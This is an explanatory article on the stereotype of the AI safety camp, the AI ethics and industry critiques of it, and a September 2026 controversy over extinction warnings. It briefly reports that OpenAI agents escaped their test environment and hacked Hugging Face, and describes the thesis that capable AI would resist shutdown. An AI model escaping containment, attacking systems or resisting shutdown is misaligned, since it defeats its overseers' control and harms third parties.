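# The stereotype of the AI safety camp and how well it fits

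## What the stereotype says and where it came from

AI safety here means research and advocacy that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing a catastrophe. The safety camp is made up of the people and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic or existential risk from AI. They work in universities, AI companies, charities and campaign groups, and they disagree on much. Yet journalists, rival researchers and politicians tend to describe them in one way, as people who think mostly about human extinction, treat it as an engineering problem of control, believe the hype about AI, doubt that developers can do much to change the outcome, and take their motives from effective altruism and longtermism. In September 2026 the argument over the safety camp and its warnings reached the White House.

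Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the camp's worry about it concerns the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) describes this as the problem of how to build systems that "try to do what we want them to do". The control problem is the difficulty of keeping a very capable system under human direction. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, although safeguards might keep a system under control even if its goals were bad. But few people know how to design a safeguard against something much cleverer than its designers, so writers tend to merge the two problems when they discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most mental tasks.

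AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and funding network that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It started with global poverty, and many of its thinkers later turned to AI and other possible disasters. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists have an obvious reason to fear extinction, because it would prevent all later generations from existing, but people who expect to die in the catastrophe have reason to fear it even if they aren't longtermists.

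### The six parts

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, who oppose the stereotype, give the fullest record of it in *Views on AI aren't binary* (September 2024). They list six things that people commonly attribute to the safety camp, beside a mirror-image list for AI ethics. *Views on AI aren't binary* is a revision of *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (December 2023), and the table condenses the revised wording.

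| | Stereotype of the safety camp | Stereotype of AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Human extinction, brought about by a powerful AI whose goals do not fit human interests | Social harms such as inequality, bias, mistreatment of workers and environmental damage |
| Where the danger lies | The alignment or control problem: the difficulty of perfectly specifying complex human objectives in code | Human prejudice and structural inequality, which technology reflects and amplifies |
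| Kind of problem | Technical | Social |
| Recent AI hype | Justified | Unjustified |
| Developers' power over the outcome | Some, but geopolitics, economics and game theory partly determine the future | A great deal, so developers should answer for what they build |
| EA and longtermism | Motivated by them | Rejects them |

Bristow and colleagues describe both columns in order to reject them. In the first version, they called each stereotype "way too simplistic" and advised readers short of time to skip the caricatures and go straight to the rebuttal. Their material came largely from the press, personal blogs and social media, according to their abstract from a 2024 conference on AI and ethics. These sources are good evidence that the stereotype circulates, but they don't show how many people hold it or which of its six parts they hold most firmly. Bristow and colleagues also withheld some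 references because the topic was sensitive, so readers cannot trace every grievance to the person who voiced it.

Several of the entries are unclear. The one about hype being justified must mean that members of the camp find the excitement about AI warranted, because "hype" ordinarily means claims that go beyond the evidence, often with a commercial motive, and nobody could think those justified. The phrase about specifying objectives "in code" is narrow, since developers of today's language models train them on data and feedback and do not write human values out as a program. Bristow and colleagues define the control problem more broadly in their glossary, as the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what we want, and name specification as only part of the cause.

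The entry on developers changed between versions. In the 2023 version, "humans" had some agency but faced economic and game-theoretic dynamics "out of our control". (Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. The case people have in mind is a race in which each company would like everyone to slow down but fears slowing down alone.) The 2024 version replaces "humans" with "developers", adds geopolitics, and puts the dynamics out of "individuals' control". The earlier wording comes close to fatalism about the whole species, whereas someone who accepts the later wording can think that no single engineer or company could stop the race and still campaign for a treaty that would.

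A rival stereotype gives at least some developers nearly all the power over the outcome, rather than little. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson divides people who worry about AI risk into an "Orthodox" and a "Reform" branch. In *Reform AI Alignment*, he writes that Orthodox believers tend to think humanity's survival depends on what "a few elite engineers" do over the next decade or two.

Bristow and colleagues reject the two columns, arguing that people combine entries from both and that some groups fit neither, such as the effective accelerationists (e/acc), who want AI development to go faster. They also find that both communities want regulation, support many of the same policies, and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously. These claims are plausible, but Bristow and colleagues knew of no comprehensive map of opinion when they wrote, and some of the partial maps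 they reprint come from social media posts.

The paper accepts two of the stereotype's six parts as descriptions of actual people. Under the heading of real differences, it says that the safety camp does look for technical solutions to abstract problems and does doubt that developers can mitigate the dangers. It mainly disputes the idea that all six parts go together.

### Disputed labels

Part of the argument is about the names of the two sides. Bristow and colleagues object to using "safety" only for work on extinction, because a person singled out by a biased police system also has a safety problem. "AI safety" used to cover practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to an April 2023 Washington Post guide preserved in ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. "Ethics" is no better as a name for the other side, since effective altruism and longtermism are also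 positions in moral philosophy. "Alignment" can serve as a euphemism, because "misalignment" understates the harm to a job applicant rejected by a biased algorithm. Many in AI ethics also use "existential" for threats to particular people or communities, while the safety camp uses it for threats to all of humanity.

The labels "near term" and "long term" now fit worst. Bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, so "near term" is wrong about them, and it can suggest that the people who study them are short-sighted. "Long term" flatters the people it describes and may be wrong about the dates, because people who expect a catastrophe within ten years are not asking anyone to care about the distant future. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, wants to drop both terms. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*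 (2024), he recounts that the most respected forecast of 2020 put the median arrival of transformative AI three decades away, and that within four years many estimates had fallen below ten years.

### How the picture spread

Some of the stereotype has a basis in the field's founding texts. Häggström traces the main ideas to work by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2009 Yudkowsky wrote about the fragility of human values, the idea that a small error in a powerful system's values could be disastrous. In 2013 he wrote about the feedback loop that would follow once AI could improve itself. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent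 system will seek resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal, because both help it reach that goal. Bostrom used the example of a machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips. Someone who read only these texts could easily conclude that the field was abstract, technical and preoccupied with extinction.

By 2022 reporters were describing a feud between researchers on AI ethics and researchers on alignment. In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, published by Vox that August, Piper (2022) wrote that the two camps "sometimes stridently dislike each other" (excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project), though they often worked on similar problems. Ethics researchers saw alignment researchers as obsessing over problems that might never come, while alignment researchers saw much corporate ethics work as glorified public relations. Piper also quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder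 of the AI company Anthropic, who conceded that some people in long-term policy ignore or minimise present harms. Häggström recalls that in a talk that November, Aaronson said he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

Two open letters in 2023 brought the feud to a mass audience. The first, in March, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the second, later that spring, was a short statement on the risk of extinction. Days after the first letter, Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described a technology industry split into camps. In September, the essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described one faction as worried about "far-future risks that sound like science fiction".

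### September 2026

Three years later the quarrel reached millions of people who had never heard of either camp. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

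Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, said that more senior employees were generally more worried. Hubinger's figure is a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He gave it as a personal view about future systems. In a BBC report that MyJoyOnline reprinted, he calls the risk from existing models "low". Press accounts soon confused the details. *'We need more time'* (2026), in The Indian Express, attributes the 10 per cent figure to Coxon.

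The same article reports that Josh Engels left the AGI safety team at Google DeepMind to join METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) He announced the move on the weekend of 12 and 13 September, three weeks after leaving. He saw a "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years but declined to give a number. The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reports that Bilal Chughtai, a DeepMind colleague in the same field, also resigned and called on companies to slow their race and accept more transparency. Several safety researchers had left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly criticized the company, but this time the audience was larger and the companies' chiefs responded differently.

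On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors, and how a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down was worth the drawbacks, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*.

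On 10 September, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered; his worry was losing to China (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). On 14 September he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) connects the posts to a story already popular among Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, had spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". ("Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity.) Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September alarm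 was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, linked to the election season.

The Defense Department attacked the camp's supposed philosophy. One of its posts, which appears in Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, read "Americanism, not effective altruism." But calls to restrict AI came from both left and right. The socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon both demanded restrictions at the same Washington conference that month. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, while Bannon wanted a slower pace and a national regulator.

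### What a test of the stereotype can settle

Coxon fits the six-part stereotype only partly. He fears extinction, which matches it, but he came from the side of the industry that makes models more capable. He also held two companies responsible for their choices, even while he described Anthropic as "locked in a race". One person is little evidence about a group, but his case shows why three questions need separate answers: whether the stereotype is accurate on average, whether it fits individuals, and whether it bears on the truth of the warnings.

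Surveys, counts of research papers and records of grants can test whether the stereotype is accurate on average. Bristow and colleagues recommend testing contested claims empirically where possible. The answer will depend on who counts as a member. A sample of people with effective altruist grants will have ties to effective altruism, but a sample of everyone who signed an open letter may not. Members may also disagree in ways that an average doesn't show. In the forum thread *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* one participant complains that the community's name lumps together people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, with people who do not.

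Each part of a stereotype can be true of most members of a group even if most members don't fit the whole stereotype. Suppose that each of the six parts were true of 80 per cent of the safety camp. If the parts were independent, only about 26 per cent of members (0.8 to the sixth power) would fit all six. Views on these subjects surely cluster, which would raise the share, but to no more than 80 per cent.

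Whether AI endangers humanity is a separate question. The orthogonality thesis, for example, is true or false regardless of who believes it. Bristow and colleagues borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a general concept and the particular conceptions people form of it. A critic can reject one conception of AI safety, including its favoured philosophy and its picture of the future, and still accept the concept. Sacks could be right that a rich network spreads the warnings, and Hubinger could also be right that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence.

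Motives do matter when outsiders have to take someone's word, and few readers can check Coxon's report that executives express fear in private. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* says he left two months before his company shares were due to vest. That is some evidence that he is sincere, but not that his forecast is correct.

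## The case made by AI ethics critics

AI ethics researchers objected to warnings like Coxon's years before he resigned, and most of their objections don't depend on whether the people giving such warnings are sincere. They argue that companies already use AI in ways that hurt people, and that talk of superintelligent machines makes it harder to hold those companies responsible. They also point out that the people who decide which dangers count as serious are seldom the people AI is hurting. The best-known statement of this case is from March 2023, when some of them responded to the first of that year's two open letters.

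### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable by outsiders, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to pause. The institute is a think tank that works on extreme, large-scale risks. Its staff wrote the letter with advice from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others.

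The signatories described a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that not even their creators can understand or reliably control. They asked whether we should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, risk losing control of civilisation, and let machines flood our information channels with propaganda. They wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. They also wanted measures that would outlast the pause, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media, independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research.

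By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu, so the list reached well beyond the safety camp.

The letter's first footnote cites research on the risks of AI, beginning with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues wrote the paper, which is about the harms of ever larger language models. A "stochastic parrot" is their name for a system that strings together likely sequences of words without understanding them. They published a reply to the letter within days of its release.

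### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The reply appeared on 31 March on the site of the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2023), which Gebru founded. She and her co-authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, and had proposed watermarks for synthetic media in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned out the useful parts.

The critics' argument starts with language. They wrote that calling a text generator a "powerful digital mind" with "human-competitive intelligence" inflates what it can do and makes people imagine a sentient being behind the words. In their view, people who imagine one will trust the output of a system like ChatGPT too readily. Those people will also blame the system when something goes wrong, because a mind seems to act for itself. The critics wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but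 with their builders."

Bender has since given everyday examples of how this works. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a podcast about the book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she discusses the sentence "AI needs lots and lots of data". She says that people who want to build a certain system are amassing the data. The sentence leaves out those people and makes the system sound more impressive than it is. The same thing happens when a newspaper reports that an algorithm turned down a job applicant, but doesn't mention the employer who bought the algorithm and never checked it.

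The authors held builders responsible and wanted laws that bind them. They said people should always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model design and answer for what their products produce. In their view, this could start at once, without agreement about what AI will be like in ten years.

They accused the letter of addressing none of the harms already under way, and named these:

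- Companies exploit workers and commit "massive data theft" to make products that profit a handful of firms.
- Synthetic media is spreading fast, which reproduces systems of oppression and endangers the information that people rely on.
- Power is concentrating in a few hands, which worsens social inequities.

They also named the people they had in mind: immigrants facing "digital border walls", women forced to wear certain clothing, workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. They argued that these people should have a say in what happens to AI, and that neither technology executives nor academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should decide for them. They rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to a future that companies had chosen for profit. They blamed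 the letter's priorities on longtermism, noting that the letter listed eugenics, which did terrible harm, among technologies with only "potentially catastrophic" effects.

The reply is unfair to the letter in one respect. The signatories did ask about propaganda and lost jobs. They also called for audits and liability, which are close to what DAIR wanted. But they raised propaganda and job losses as questions about what we should allow in future, and said nothing about data workers or artists.

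The reply's claim about inflated abilities has held up worst, because models have improved enormously since GPT-4. The claim about accountability doesn't depend on it, since a company that releases a very capable system is at least as responsible for the results as one that releases a poor chatbot. The accountability claim is also compatible with the alignment problem, so someone who fears that AI will slip out of human control can accept all of it. If a tiger escapes from a zoo, we can say that the tiger acted on its own and still hold the zoo responsible, because the zoo chose to keep an animal it could not fully control.

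### Whose safety counts

Soon after the letter, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google and began warning that AI might destroy humanity. On CNN he said Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Google had fired Gebru in 2020 after she refused to withdraw the parrots paper.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, had also left Google after organising staff against a contract for military drones. She says the company forced her out, and the company says she chose to go. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called it stunning that anyone could deny that present harms are existential when Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers feel them most. She took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me."

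Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes a fuller version of her criticism, which Whittaker gave to Slate. She said AI systems already threaten or damage the existence of many people, including low-wage workers and people in countries on the edge of climate catastrophe. If we treat a risk as big enough to care about only when it would also reach the most privileged person in the world, she argued, we imply that threats to everyone else don't matter until they matter for that person. Whittaker acknowledged that nobody says this out loud, but she thought the structure of the argument she was criticizing implied it.

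The usual definition of existential risk gives Gebru's point some support. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she recalls asking Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. By that standard, a disaster could wipe out whole peoples and still not count as existential if enough others survived and recovered, and the people best placed to survive most disasters are rich.

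The critics also care about whose warnings are heard. Whittaker said the earliest and most concrete warnings about AI mostly came from women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, while the press treated Hinton's warning as the moment when the truth came out. Such warnings come early because a system's failures are most obvious to the people it fails. On the KQED podcast, Hanna cites Gebru's research with Joy Buolamwini, which found that facial analysis software did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She also cites Sasha Costanza-Chock's work on airport scanners that flag trans people's bodies as anomalies.

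*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro, puts the argument into academic form. It draws on the Caribbean theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that modern Western thought takes one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, to stand for all of humanity. On this view, deciding what AI safety covers means deciding whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Silva tested the idea by having a language model sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The model classified 2,182 papers as safety and 4,226 as ethics.

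Only 11 per cent of the safety abstracts mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics abstracts. A mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers in either field that focused on race, three used the vocabulary of safety to describe racial harm.

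Some of this follows from the definitions. Silva defined safety narrowly, around misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and classed work on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem. Silva acknowledges that this partly guarantees that research on race counts as ethics, and therefore also looks at vocabulary and at where papers appeared. But the finding that no safety paper names Black communities still depends on the sorting, since a paper about bias against Black users would usually have been classed as ethics. Even among the ethics papers, only 77, or under 2 per cent, name Black communities.

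Two other findings are harder to explain away. Several papers in the sample found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English, yet presented this as an ethics problem rather than a safety problem. And most of leading AI companies' published safety frameworks set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Under most of these frameworks, a company must act if its model could help make a bioweapon, but not if the model systematically disadvantages Black people applying for jobs or housing.

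Silva concludes that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. The counts alone can't establish this, because we would expect the same counts if two fields had simply divided the work between them.

### The safety camp's answer

The safety camp gave its basic answer on the same day as DAIR's reply. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to labour, weaponisation and environmental degradation, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. It said these problems and the risks of more powerful AI were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

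A more direct answer to Whittaker is that extinction would kill every low-wage worker and every refugee along with the billionaires, and the workers and refugees would have had the least say in whether to run the risk. They would probably also suffer first and worst in a catastrophe that stopped short of extinction. Wanting to prevent such a catastrophe therefore doesn't serve the privileged in particular.

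Whittaker's argument is strongest if the danger is imaginary, as she believed. She told Fast Company that she saw no evidence of a "spark of consciousness" in these models and that we can still unplug the servers. But the safety camp fears a capable system with bad goals that resists shutdown, and such a system need not be conscious. If the chance of that were one in ten, a cleaner would have as much reason to fear it as Musk has, and we would not need privilege to explain why people prioritized it. If the chance were negligible, Whittaker's explanation would be much more plausible. People who disagree about whose safety counts are often disagreeing about this probability.

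A person can consistently care about both kinds of harm, but this answer doesn't tell a government or a funder how to divide money and attention between them. Some leading figures do rank them. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and said that once we are all extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". That is true, but it would justify neglecting almost anything. The answer also doesn't meet DAIR's demand that the people AI affects most should help to decide. A warehouse worker and an AI executive may face the same risk of extinction, but the executive gets far more of the gains from taking that risk.

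AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, doubts that the two concerns can be reconciled as easily as the institute suggests. In its September 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that increasingly powerful models carry long-term risks and that future people matter, but they reject AGI as the sole focus. They think many people treat its arrival as a given, when it is one possible outcome that policy could promote or avoid.

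Müller and Spielkamp mainly criticise a calculation in which even a 1 per cent chance of preventing extinction, multiplied by the huge number of people who might live in future, outweighs any benefit to people alive now. They object that the 1 per cent is somebody's opinion, not a measured frequency like that of a coin landing heads. They add that the calculation leaves out rights, which on many moral views nobody may trade away for a larger benefit elsewhere. It may also favour dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could erode democracy, and a weakened democracy could fail to coordinate against a later threat to everyone. Müller and Spielkamp find this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI and think longtermists neglect it, though they concede that showing such a bias would take empirical research. They conclude that work on present accountability and work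 on long-term safety could inform each other, but not while one framework "is designed to override the other".

This is a good objection to anyone who relies on the calculation. But Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is alarming even without that calculation. With about eight billion people alive, it implies over 800 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. His figure is just as much an opinion, so the complaint about false precision still applies. But refusing to estimate doesn't remove the need to decide how much precaution to take. Müller and Spielkamp want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", and nobody can choose between guardrails without some idea of what is likely. Most of the work they recommend deals with more immediate problems. It includes assessments of how systems affect fundamental rights, tests of what chatbots tell voters before elections,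 and investigations into data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI.

### How the critics restated the case in 2026

In 2023 the critics were responding to warnings from a think tank and a list of professors. By autumn 2026 the heads of the AI companies were giving the warnings themselves, and Gebru directed her criticism at them. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that several of those executives joined President Trump at the White House on 29 September to sign voluntary safety standards. Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that Musk, Altman and Amodei were marketing their systems as "all-knowing" and "superintelligent" when they should have been discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She accused them of lobbying to police themselves to avoid liability under existing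 laws.

The 2023 reply called for new regulation to force disclosure. In 2026 she put more weight on existing laws, and she suspected that the rules under discussion amounted to regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve their own interests. She still held that builders must answer for what they build.

She also gave more attention to money and the state. Speaking to Duran in November, she linked the warnings to the share offerings OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and the defence contracts they wanted. She heard in the warnings a coded message that the machine will bring utopia if the right people control it and the apocalypse if anyone else does. In a CNN interview summarised in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she added that treating AI mainly as a national security issue does not help society, and that citizens can influence how companies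 develop AI and how people use it.

An essay in Prospect on the September alarm quotes Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, reporters believed people from the industry, whether hopeful or terrified, and either ignored the critics or put them in the "sceptics box". She wants many kinds of expertise to count, because AI companies have power over many parts of life. Through his work on training models, Coxon learned things about AI companies that outsiders could not easily learn, but he gained no special knowledge of labour markets or policing.

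Bender has also extended her argument about language in an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which maintains that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend products and generate text, and the shared label suggests a single flexible intelligence where there are really separate, purpose-built systems. This is a fair complaint about headlines on what "AI" will do. It has less force against the warnings of 2026, which concerned the successors of large language models, because a single large language model can already translate, write software and prove theorems.

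Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, made the point closest to the 2023 reply. In a passage that Prospect quotes, he writes that if we build regulations around a "future fantasy", we lose sight of who holds power now and give up on governing the technology we have. The essay's own list of present dangers is longer than DAIR's was. It includes energy-hungry data centres and lost jobs. Like the safety camp's list, it also includes malicious users who might disrupt the internet or, with more difficulty, get help building bioweapons.

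The objection about power has spread beyond AI ethics. Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI company Adaption, said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that much of the talk about slowing down is about "who gets to dictate who slows down". On this view, a few large companies would set the pace and everyone else would have to accept it.

Not everyone who works on present harms saw the September warnings as a rival cause. Miranda Bogen directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, which studies how AI affects people today and has not focused on self-improving systems. In Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*, she traced both present harms and the dangers raised in the warnings to companies that feel pressure to move fast, and so release products and train new models before working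 out whether people want the result.

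## The case made by industry and the political right

Investors, technology executives and conservatives describe the safety camp in much the same terms as Gebru and Whittaker do, but most of them want fewer new rules for AI companies. Marc Andreessen set out their case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published a week after that spring's statement on extinction. He co-founded a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. According to *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023), he wrote the essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

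### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen borrowed an idea that economists use to explain why reform movements so often disappoint the reformers. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, devout Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was destroying society, and bootleggers gained from it because they no longer had legal competition. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI poses an existential risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept start-ups and free rivals out of the market.

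Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, because the Baptists are naive and the bootleggers know what they want. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but by his account the big banks shaped the law and are now much larger. Even if AI could kill everyone and all those warning about it are sincere, a badly drafted law might do little except protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition. Sincere campaigns can also backfire without any bootleggers. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the campaigners have so far only accelerated the technology they fear.

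Andreessen then blurs his own distinction by adding that anyone who takes a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. By that rule, we should suspect seismologists of exaggerating the danger of earthquakes, but that suspicion would not help us judge the danger. The rule would also apply to Andreessen, whose firm profits if governments leave AI alone. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, points out that Andreessen never examines his own motives.

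He also calls the worry about AI risk a cult. He compares it to movements that expect the faithful to live in a purified world after an apocalypse, and mentions that its donors included Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto entrepreneur whom a jury later convicted of fraud. But he accepts that attacking motives isn't enough, so he also argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and therefore has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

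This argument fails for the same reason as Whittaker's point about consciousness, because a chess program can beat a person without wanting anything in the way a person does. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's own test environment, so owning an AI doesn't guarantee control of it. Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks what would falsify the belief that AI will kill us, and how we would know we were getting into a danger zone. Governments need answers to both questions before they can write sensible rules.

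He wants companies of every size to build AI as fast as they can, with no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. He argues that laws already forbid hacking, theft and bioweapons, so governments should enforce them and use AI for defence. He thinks the greatest danger is that China will win the AI race. He dismisses AI ethics as well as the safety camp, treating concern about hate speech, misinformation and biased algorithms as a second kind of doom-mongering, and tells readers not to let the "thought police" suppress AI.

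a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* continues the argument, applying it to advocacy groups that campaign for consumer protection and giving it as the firm's reason for building its own political programme. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses big AI companies of stressing danger in order to block competing open-source projects. Its tone is milder than Andreessen's, and it accepts that job losses and AI-enabled warfare deserve serious attention.

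### The charges of autumn 2026

By September 2026 most versions of the story cast Anthropic as the bootlegger and effective altruism as the Baptist church. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay published in The Free Press on 14 September, Shyam Sankar (2026), chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". He argued that its followers weigh everyone's interests on one scale, and so have no reason to put America before other countries, humanity before shrimp, or their own children before distant generations. He compared them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. According to The Free Press Journal, he also used Bankman-Fried as a warning that talk of saving humanity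 can hide self-interest.

Grant records support Sankar's claim that effective altruists fund AI safety organisations. He infers from their philosophy that they want to take control of the future away from everyone else, but the inference is poor. Someone can care equally about Americans and Kenyans without believing that he should rule either. And many of the proposals Sankar opposes would give power to Congress or a public agency, which voters can influence at least a little.

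David Sacks, who spent the first year of Trump's term as the president's AI czar, made the "psyop" charge more specific. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that after Coxon's resignation, Sacks and his co-hosts devoted much of the next episode of their podcast, All-In, to the charge. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

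Alexander Muse lays out the evidence in his newsletter, Amuse on X, from a position sympathetic to Sacks. The Wall Street Journal published its story at 7:46 pm Eastern time, 18 minutes before Coxon posted. Coxon's account had almost no history. The first three people to quote his thread did so within 15 minutes, and all three worked for organisations that campaign or publish warnings about AI: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has supported at least two of those organisations.

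This shows that Coxon talked to a reporter in advance and that people who campaign on AI quickly shared a post about their cause. Neither fact is surprising. Newspapers often interview someone before an announcement and agree not to publish until it is made. Sacks went further, suggesting that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. Muse calls this an allegation and says Coxon's earlier fellowship and scholarship fit either account. He also concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post. Coxon told the Fox News presenter Bret Baier that he had worked with no one.

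The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* is less cautious, stating that Coxon "clearly arrived at Anthropic with the idea of quitting in mind". The evidence is that he had been there only a few months, but he had previously worked at OpenAI, and people sometimes join a company and find they dislike it.

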